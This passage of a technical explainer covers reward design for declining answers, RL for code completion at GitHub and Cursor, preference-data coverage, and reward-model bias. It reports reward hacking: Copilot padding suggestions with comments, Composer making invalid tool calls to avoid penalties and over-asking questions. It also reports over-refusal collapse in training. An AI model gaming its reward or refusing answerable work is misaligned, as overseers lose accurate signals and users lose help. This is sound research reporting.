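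Xu and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO. They trained separately on TriviaQA to test general knowledge. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined.

| | Arithmetic | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, no instructions | 36 / 59 / 5 | 59 / 39 / 2 | 25 / 74 / 2 |
| Llama 2-Chat, told to be careful | 24 / 31 / 45 | 42 / 36 / 21 | 10 / 36 / 54 |
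| PPO, helpfulness pairs only | 27 / 41 / 32 | 52 / 37 / 12 | 17 / 57 / 26 |
| PPO, with refusal pairs | 32 / 12 / 56 | 50 / 18 / 32 | 17 / 40 / 43 |

The trained model made about 11 fewer arithmetic errors than the uninstructed model for each right answer it lost. The figure was about 4 on GSM8K and just over 2 on TriviaQA, so training is a net gain on all three tests even when c = 1. Instructing the model to be careful lost more right answers than training did on every test. The trained model was also more selective, declining 4 per cent of additions and 90 per cent of multiplications, whereas the original declined all kinds of arithmetic about equally often.

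None of these models would be good enough for the dispatcher. On arithmetic, 73 per cent of the answers the trained model gave were right, well below a 90 per cent threshold. On GSM8K, only 30 per cent of its answers were right, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher even with c = 1.

A system can also sample several answers to each question and decline if they disagree. Xu and colleagues tested this with five samples and a second model call to extract the answer from each, which took ten times as much computation at inference. The sampling method made more errors than the trained policy on arithmetic (20 per cent against 12) but far fewer on GSM8K (23 per cent against 40). Training avoids the extra computation, but it seems to transfer less well to unfamiliar questions.

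### Rewarding confidence only when it fits the answer

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user or another program to decide which answers to use. Preference training makes these statements less trustworthy, because reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. This bias may also explain why the model trained with a length penalty was overconfident.

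Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tried two corrections, neither of which needs known answers. One retrains the reward model on four versions of each preference pair, so that it prefers high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. The labels are rough, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. The other removes the stated confidence, scores the answer alone, and adjusts the reward:

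reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the recent average is 2. An answer scoring 3 gets a reward of 3.8 with 90 per cent confidence and 2.4 with 20 per cent. An answer scoring 1 gets 0.2 with 90 per cent confidence and 1.6 with 20 per cent. The adjustment therefore favours high confidence on above-average answers and low confidence on below-average ones.

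The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without writing out any working. Its accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary PPO's throughout.

| | Calibration error: PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward | AUROC: PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SciQ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
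| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Calibration error fell on every test, but AUROC stayed close to chance. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would work little better than before. On GSM8K the model's stated confidence was still far too high, because it got only about a tenth of the problems right.

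Two weaknesses may limit the adjusted reward. It compares scores from different prompts, which may not be comparable. It is also linear in confidence, so when the expected score is above average, a policy maximizes its expected reward by stating complete certainty, even if its answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### A three-valued reward

If the developer has reference answers, the reward can use the threshold formula directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model compared each answer with the reference. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved documents that may or may not contain the answer. These are the results on CRAG for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

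| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| DPO, best of four rounds | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated refusals, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-valued reward halved the remaining errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. DPO improved when the researchers refreshed its preference pairs after each round, but got worse again in the fourth round. Fixed pairs may work poorly for this task because the questions a model can answer change as it trains.

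Xu and colleagues had tried the same three reward values with PPO and found them worse than their learned reward model. Wei and colleagues report the opposite, and each team was testing its own method. Part of the disagreement could come from how well answers were checked, since Xu and colleagues used simple rules to judge correctness. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based one, the policy declined about 96 per cent of questions and got essentially none right. A strict rule can reject a correct answer for its wording, which makes answering seem unlikely to be rewarded.

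The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters only in some groups of answers. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers, of which five are right, two are wrong and one is a refusal. With a penalty of c = 1, the average reward is 0.375, which is higher than the refusal's reward of 0, so training discourages the refusal. With c = 9, the average is −1.625, so training encourages it. In a group with only refusals and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size, as He et al. showed.

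### Models that decline too much

Over-refusal, which means declining questions the model could have answered, is easy to miss because it lowers the error rate. Wei and colleagues also trained a model to imitate refusals on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the original model got 83.0 per cent of problems right. The retrained model got 2.4 per cent right and declined 91.3 per cent. The model trained with the three-valued reward got 84.6 per cent right and declined 2.7 per cent.

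Heavier penalties can cause the same collapse in reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with four values of the penalty c. Before training, the model answered 70.1 per cent of questions correctly, so at c = 2.34 answering every question earned the same reward as declining every question.

| Penalty c | Threshold | Questions declined after training |
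|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With the heaviest penalty, the model declined every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts, although a well-trained model should still have answered these. It had learned to decline regardless of the question. Declining everything was better than answering everything, which would have lost an average of 2.1 points per question. This collapse is also hard to reverse, because when every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no learning signal. According to its full title, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a repair for such collapses.

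The model was small and the runs lasted only 100 steps, but the result is still a warning for the dispatcher's developer, who would want a penalty of about 9. Starting with a small c and raising it gradually might give the policy time to learn which questions it can answer, though the experiment did not test this.

Two other methods vary the reward for declining. *TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL's reward for fixing the threshold at 50 per cent however hard the questions are, and instead varies the reward with the share of attempts that succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for declining at 1 minus the estimated chance of success on that question. The reward falls towards −1 if the model declines much more often than expected, and rises towards 1 if it declines much less often.

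Such adjustments may prevent a collapse, but they tie the reward less closely to the harm an error does. A fixed threshold can be reasonable because hard questions already lower p, and the right threshold for the dispatcher depends on how much harm the wrong hospital would do, not on how hard the question is.

### When an unanswered question also does harm

So far, declining has earned 0, which assumes that the user loses nothing by it. A dispatcher who gets no answer has to search for a hospital while the patient waits. If declining earns r points, where a negative r is a cost, answering pays when

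p > (c + r) / (1 + c)

With c = 9, a 2-point penalty for declining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90 to 70 per cent. If the penalty for declining is as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always give its best guess. In a code editor, showing no suggestion does almost no harm.

Wei and colleagues trained models with c = 1 and three values of r. They ranked the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes that a refusal neither helps nor hurts the user. The last two columns show the score for users who lose or gain half a point from each refusal.

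| r in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, refusal worth 0 | Worth −0.5 | Worth +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 23.1 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 25.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 17.9 | 51.6 |

A developer who values refusals should train with a positive r, as the formula suggests. But when scoring deducted half a point for each refusal, the model trained with r = 0 did slightly better than the one trained with that penalty. This is a reason to try several values of r instead of relying on the formula alone.

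A length penalty also changes the threshold, because refusals are short. If declining saves 50 tokens and the penalty is 1 point per 100 tokens, a refusal gains half a point over an answer. With c = 1, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although the harm from errors hasn't changed. A developer who trains for both speed and reliability can prevent this by removing the length advantage of refusals, for example by giving them the same length penalty as a typical answer.

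A refusal also takes less of the user's time if it identifies what is needed for an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to follow a refusal with a question or a brief statement of what information is missing. If the right hospital depends on whether the patient is a child, a dispatcher can answer a question about the patient's age in a few seconds, whereas a plain refusal would leave them to do a full search.

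When a reasoning model declines also matters. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model stop partway through its reasoning, which immediately triggers a fallback such as passing the question to someone else. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the model should stop once its chance of success falls below the reward for stopping. At 50 tokens a second, a model that stops after 500 tokens instead of failing after 5,000 saves 90 seconds, which a dispatcher could use to call a burns unit.

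Training also sets the same threshold for declining for every user, although more refusals are acceptable when planning next week's hospital transfer than during an emergency call. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, would let one model handle both cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) aims for the same flexibility without training the model to decline.

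## Code completion trained on what developers accept

A code completion tool suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. GitHub, which makes Copilot, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have described how they train models for this. Suggestions must arrive much faster than an X-ray report, and the preferences can come from what programmers do instead of from paid raters. The stakes are lower than in radiology, because programmers can usually dismiss an unwanted suggestion at a glance, and most projects test or review code before anyone relies on it.

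### A suggestion expires at the next keystroke

A suggestion fits the file only as it stood when the editor requested it. In Meta's internal tool, the editor discards a suggestion once the programmer types another character or moves the cursor (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*). Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds, so most suggestions can appear only during a pause. At one stage, 47 per cent of the suggestions Meta's model generated never appeared on screen.

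An earlier Meta paper, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), reports that developers were content to wait 300 to 500 milliseconds but not more than a second. Meta therefore limits single-line suggestions to 25 tokens and longer ones to 120. At 50 tokens a second, suggestions of those lengths would take 0.5 and 2.4 seconds to generate.

### Acceptance as a preference

The vendor Augment Code argues in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) that asking programmers to choose between two suggestions would disrupt their work. The editor instead records one suggestion and what the programmer did with it. Augment Code trains a separate reward model on these records, and claims that this improved its completions as much as doubling the size of the completion model would.

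Programmers may reject a suggestion because it is bad or because they don't want one at that moment, as *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out. A rejected suggestion can also help, for example by reminding the programmer of the right function even though its arguments are wrong. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's training in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if they only stopped to answer the phone.

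An acceptance is also ambiguous, because some programmers accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) found that users accepted 65.9 per cent of suggestions, but only 49.1 per cent after excluding those they deleted or heavily edited. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of Copilot, checked whether accepted code was still there after 30 seconds and at later points up to 10 minutes. It argues that a wrong suggestion wastes the programmer's time twice, first in reading it and then in removing it.

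The acceptance rate also favours short suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 40 per cent of 10-character suggestions and 25 per cent of 60-character ones. The short ones have the higher rate but yield an average of only 4 accepted characters per suggestion, compared with 15 for the long ones. At Meta, multi-line suggestions made up 16 per cent of suggestions displayed but 42 per cent of accepted characters.

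### Copilot's completion model

GitHub originally trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For the custom model described in *The road to better completions*, GitHub also measured how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

Training had three stages. The model first learned from nearly 10 million code repositories, chosen partly to teach it recent programming interfaces. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples then taught it to fill a gap in existing code, because general chat models tended to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for quality (code that compiles and follows the project's style), relevance to the surrounding code, and helpfulness (saving the programmer work).

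An early version exploited these rewards by writing longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, and it is a case of over-optimisation. The company responded by penalising unnecessary comments. The acceptance rate had favoured suggestions that were too short, while these rewards led to suggestions that were too long.

GitHub also uses a language model to score completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness before release. Training rewarded the same qualities, so this scoring might miss the same faults as the training reward. The A/B test is a stronger check. It gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares how the two groups use the completions.

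GitHub reports 35 per cent lower latency, a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate, 20 per cent more accepted and retained characters, and three times as many tokens per second. The higher throughput probably came from a smaller model or more efficient serving rather than from the reinforcement learning, though GitHub doesn't say. Removing needless comments may have helped reduce latency.

The gain in retained characters may also come partly from speed. By changing only how they served the model, Dunay and colleagues cut the median delay from 440 to 280 milliseconds for single-line suggestions and from 2,000 to 750 for longer ones. Programmers then accepted 16 per cent more characters. One change that made suggestions faster raised the acceptance rate by 8 per cent, but another lowered it slightly, possibly because more suggestions appeared when programmers didn't want them.

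GitHub could separate the two effects by delaying the new model's suggestions until they were as slow as the old model's. Any remaining gain would come from better suggestions.

### Copilot's next-edit model

Copilot also has a model that predicts the programmer's next edit, which may be on a different line. GitHub first trained it on pull requests, which are changes that a programmer submits for review. That model performed worse than an ordinary language model and often suggested nothing. Pull requests contain only the finished change, not the order of the edits, and they include almost no examples of when to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company editing code. Fine-tuning on these recordings produced the first model that beat ordinary language models.

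For reinforcement learning, GitHub used a large reasoning model to grade each suggested edit on whether it was correct and how easy the displayed change was to read. The team updated the grading criteria as it found new kinds of unhelpful edits. GitHub used programmers' acceptances in A/B tests to decide which models to release, but not directly as the reward. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidate models failed to replace the one in use.

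The table gives GitHub's results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the model it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that they are relative changes and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
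| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose in May and November because the model made fewer unwanted suggestions, while programmers accepted about as many as before. This was still an improvement, since developers had complained of too many suggestions. GitHub attributes the November model's lower latency to shorter prompts, shorter responses and reusing more of the computation from earlier requests, but gives no figure for the reduction.

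Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on usage data from individual subscribers who don't opt out, including the suggestions they accept or modify. It reports, again without figures, that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

### Accept and reject rewards in Cursor Tab

Cursor has trained its completion model, Tab, using programmers' reactions directly as the reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The penalty for a rejection is a third of the reward for an acceptance, so by the threshold formula for declining, Tab should show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. This low threshold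 suits a task where mistakes do little harm. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

A simpler design would filter the model's suggestions without changing the model. According to the post, an earlier version of Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab to avoid bad suggestions, so that the decision whether to suggest something could use everything the model had learned about code. With a filter, however, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

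Cursor's method needs programmers' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so after each update the company releases the new version and collects data for the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Using fresh data avoids one cause of over-optimisation in the gold-model experiments, where the reward model had not been trained on answers like those the policy later gave. But programmers can react only to suggestions that appear, so if Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, Cursor gets no more evidence about whether they would have been useful there.

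Cursor reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). As with Copilot's later next-edit models, nearly all the gain came from fewer interruptions.

### Retraining Composer on live use

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the updated model for regressions before releasing it.

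The company reports these A/B results for Composer 1.5, a version it released in February 2026:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. If 80 per cent of edits persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28 per cent would bring the figure to about 82 per cent. The post also doesn't explain how much of the lower latency came from training.

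Composer exploited the reward in at least two ways. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but this reward encouraged ever more of them. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

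Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because real users want to get their work done. That is plausible for faults that users notice and the reward records. In both of these cases, however, the way the reward was calculated hid the failure, so user dissatisfaction alone could not correct it.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the next version learned to be quick on easy tasks. It trained in simulated sessions with a length penalty that grows more slowly as the work gets longer:

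penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of work add 2 points to the penalty, but 3 more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The penalty is therefore much larger for a needless step on an easy task than for an extra step on a long one, which addresses the main weakness of a constant penalty per token.

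During training, Composer 2 sometimes began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor adds further rewards to training when it sees such behaviour. Cursor doesn't explain the cause, but moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty if the penalty gave more weight to reasoning tokens than to code.

### Bugs in code that people keep

All the performance figures for Copilot and Cursor come from the companies, and none of the posts reports an outside check. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) notes that companies rarely release records of what programmers accepted, which makes outside checks harder. Independent researchers can still study what happens to AI-written code in public projects. Their results cover whole products, mostly coding agents, so they are more relevant to Composer than to completion models and don't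 test the effect of reinforcement learning.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Lines written by agents were later changed or removed at about the same overall rate as lines written by people, but had a 46 per cent higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. Agents' code can therefore last as long as human code and still contain more mistakes, which a reward for persistence would miss. The burden of corrections was also greater in projects that merged more changes without review, where acceptance is weaker evidence that anyone checked the code.

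Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) urge caution about such comparisons in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, but the result for the autonomous agent Devin depended on the method. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they too found no significant overall difference in survival, but the result for corrective changes varied with how they classified the purpose of each change. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore less certain than the finding that agents' code lasts about as long as human code.

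Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on 302,600 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) and found that 22.7 per cent of the problems those commits introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were poor style or structure, not bugs. But in one case Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the resulting error stayed in Intel's librealsense project for over three weeks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that code in projects that adopted Cursor became about 9 per cent more complex than code in comparable projects that did not, which can make later changes harder in ways a programmer doesn't see when pressing Tab to accept a completion.

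Running tests could catch some of these errors earlier. But a completion is often a fragment that can't run by itself, so developers usually reward a substitute for passing tests, such as similarity to reference code, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). GitHub, however, inserts suggestions into complete projects and runs the projects' tests before releasing a model, and it plans to refine its rewards for passing tests.

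The model's developer could also penalise it when someone later has to fix its code, but with rapid retraining the penalty can come too late. In the three weeks before a maintainer defined the missing constant, a team releasing a new version every five hours could have released about 100 versions, so the penalty would apply to a suggestion from a model long out of use.

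## Preference data that leaves out speakers, subjects and situations

GitHub and Cursor can collect preferences from people using their products for ordinary work. Most developers instead train reward models on general-purpose comparisons, which may include few of the people, subjects or decisions their own model will encounter. Coverage is the extent to which preference data include the kinds of prompts the trained policy will receive and the kinds of answers it will produce.

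### How much error missing data allow

Researchers measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the policy produces an answer and how often the data contain it:

C = largest value of (policy's probability of an answer / data's probability of that answer)

A high C means poor coverage. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 in 1,000 answers in the data but half of the trained policy's output. The ratio for that kind is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. This ratio limits how wrong the reward model can be about the policy's answers:

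mean squared error on the policy's answers ≤ C × mean squared error on the data

A mean squared error of 0.01 on the data corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 points. With C = 500, the formula guarantees only that the mean squared error on the policy's answers is at most 5. That is a typical error of 2.2 points, while the dispatcher's two answers were 0.8 points apart. The error reaches this bound if all of it falls on the rare kind of answer, which then has a mean squared error of 10 and makes up half of the policy's answers.

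Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that the guarantee is even weaker for the difference between two answers' scores. The ratio then applies once to each answer, so the upper bound on the squared error grows with C².

A small KL divergence doesn't ensure good coverage. The policy in the example diverges from the distribution of the data by only about 2.8, while the final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues diverged from their supervised model by 14 and 18. Song and colleagues note that the largest ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence.

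The same calculation works for prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts in the data concerns an emergency, and all the prompts the dispatcher's model receives do, the ratio is 1,000. If no prompt in the data concerns an emergency, the formula guarantees nothing. Reward models often do better than the formula guarantees, because they generalise from one subject to another, but they can generalise errors too.

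### Why fresh samples from the policy help

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering every answer that any policy might give, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only the answers of policies near the reference model. DPO needs broader coverage because it does not use the policy's own answers during training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the preference data contain only the first two. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the rewards implied for those two, so it stays the same if both rewards fall by 0.1. But with β = 0.1, that fall cuts the two answers' combined probability from 100 to 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent goes to the third answer, which no rater has judged.

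During reinforcement learning, the policy would start producing the third answer and incur a KL penalty for it. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. This keeps the policy near the reference model, although the preference data may still cover that region poorly.

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds a KL penalty, calculated on fresh answers from the policy, to give DPO some of this protection. On the Reddit summaries, it reduced a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's divergence from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. PPO had achieved a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up.

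The fresh answers in HyPO are unlabelled, so they limit drift without teaching the model which unfamiliar answers are good. Labelled fresh answers can do both. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that with large enough batches each round of training improves coverage and makes the next round's comparisons more informative. But fresh answers won't supply speakers or situations that the prompts leave out.

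### Reward models and African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on it. They took 1,843 comparisons without code from RewardBench and translated the prompts and answers from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. They used ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

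All 17 models chose the better answer less often in the translated text. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 points in the two worst cases, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the errors concerned safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer giving a PIN, but it preferred the answer with the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" For a question about how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, another model preferred a refusal when the answers were in African American Language.

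Mire and colleagues then compared scores for the same text in the two varieties. The table gives effect sizes, which are the average differences in standard deviations. A positive value means that mainstream English scored higher.

| Comparison | Models significantly favouring mainstream English | Range of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Translated and original answers | 17 of 17 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Original and translated answers to a translated prompt | 17 of 17 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
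| Texts written by people, with no prompt | 6 of 17 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because nine models significantly favoured African American Language on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from Twitter. These texts were social media posts and transcribed speech, unlike the answers to prompts that reward models normally score. For the translated texts, speakers of African American Language rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one case, an answer ending "divided by 9 is 5" lost its "is" and became "9 5", and a reward model preferred the wrong answer, 22.5. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from poor translation.

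Missing data are a plausible cause of the rest of the gap. The researchers ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets behind 13 of the models. The average score for African American Language was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the texts written by its speakers. Nobody retrained a reward model with more text in African American Language to see whether the gap closed.

An emergency service has to understand every caller, so these results matter even though the average loss is small. If a tenth of calls were in African American Language and accuracy fell by 7 points on those calls, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points, which a developer could easily overlook. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which speakers described the frustration of switching to mainstream English to get better results from language technology. A caller in distress may not be able to switch.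 Since all 17 models lost accuracy, an ensemble of them would probably share the weakness.

The experiment scored existing answers and didn't train a policy, so it doesn't show how much worse a dispatcher's model would perform. In another study that the paper cites, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one using standard English, so a developer can't assume that the model ought to reply in the caller's dialect.

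### Harmful preferences that spread to other subjects

A reward model can also learn something harmful from comparisons on one subject and apply it to subjects the comparisons don't cover. Betley and co-authors found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026).

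The researchers had a language model write 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and 1,000 to financial ones. Each pair contained a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, which the researchers marked as better. One pair is about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The harmful answer advises that there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department, while the sound answer advises that a medical professional should see the child that day.

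Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on one set or the other. One was the reward model in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. They also fine-tuned a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. A second language model wrote 799 new test pairs covering eight kinds of advice. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. The table shows how often it did afterwards.

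| Subject of advice | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

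The spread to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, was limited. On 800 pairs of answers to such questions, the medical version preferred the harmful answer 17 per cent of the time and the financial version 37 per cent. The models seem to have learned a preference for harmful advice more than a general preference for harm.

The change barely showed in the reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. That score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training, but the unmodified Qwen-based model scored only 77.9. A developer choosing by overall score would pick either harmful version over the sound Qwen-based model. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 after the medical training and 89.8 after the financial training. Developers need to test a fine-tuned reward model on subjects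 outside the new data, just as they need to test a corrected one on the policy's own answers.

Puri and Prakash also used the same pairs to train the language models underlying the two reward models, either with DPO or by having them imitate the harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Language model and subject of training | Before training | Imitation | DPO | Reward model |
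|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama, financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |

The paper gives both 95.5 and 97.6 per cent for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs. The reward models changed most, but the comparison isn't exact because language models don't score answers. The researchers instead compared the average log probability per token that a language model assigned to each answer, which doesn't necessarily match what the model writes. When the language models answered open questions, between 1.2 and 8 per cent of answers were misaligned after imitation training, and none of 800 were misaligned after DPO.

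Part of the explanation may be that a reward model computes its score from its internal activations at a single token. Fine-tuning made these activations much more alike for sound and harmful answers, reducing the angle between them from 27.6 to about 3.5 degrees. A further shift of a few degrees then reversed the order of the scores. In the politeness control, the angle shrank by almost the same amount but the order did not reverse, although the sound answer's average lead over the harmful one fell from 37.1 points to 3.0.

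That matters to anyone who adapts a public reward model with a small, well-meant dataset, because shrinking the scores has much the same effect on training as raising β. The control also came to prefer harmful medical advice in 22 per cent of pairs, although it was trained only on sound answers. Puri and Prakash suggest this happened because the politer answers tended to be vaguer and more reassuring, like the harmful ones.

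The pairs were synthetic, most set-ups had a single run, and both reward models came from the same developer. Every training label for the harmful versions was deliberately wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what a few mistaken labels would do. Nobody trained a policy on the altered reward models.

### More annotators and more languages

One remedy is to collect comparisons from more people on more kinds of tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used judgments from more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The dataset has 40,476 samples in four subsets: general requests, science and mathematics, code, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science subset, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the relevant language for the multilingual subset.

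The table gives the accuracy of reward models that all started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors despite differences in length and formatting. JudgeBench tests whether it can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to hard questions.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% |
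| Three English subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
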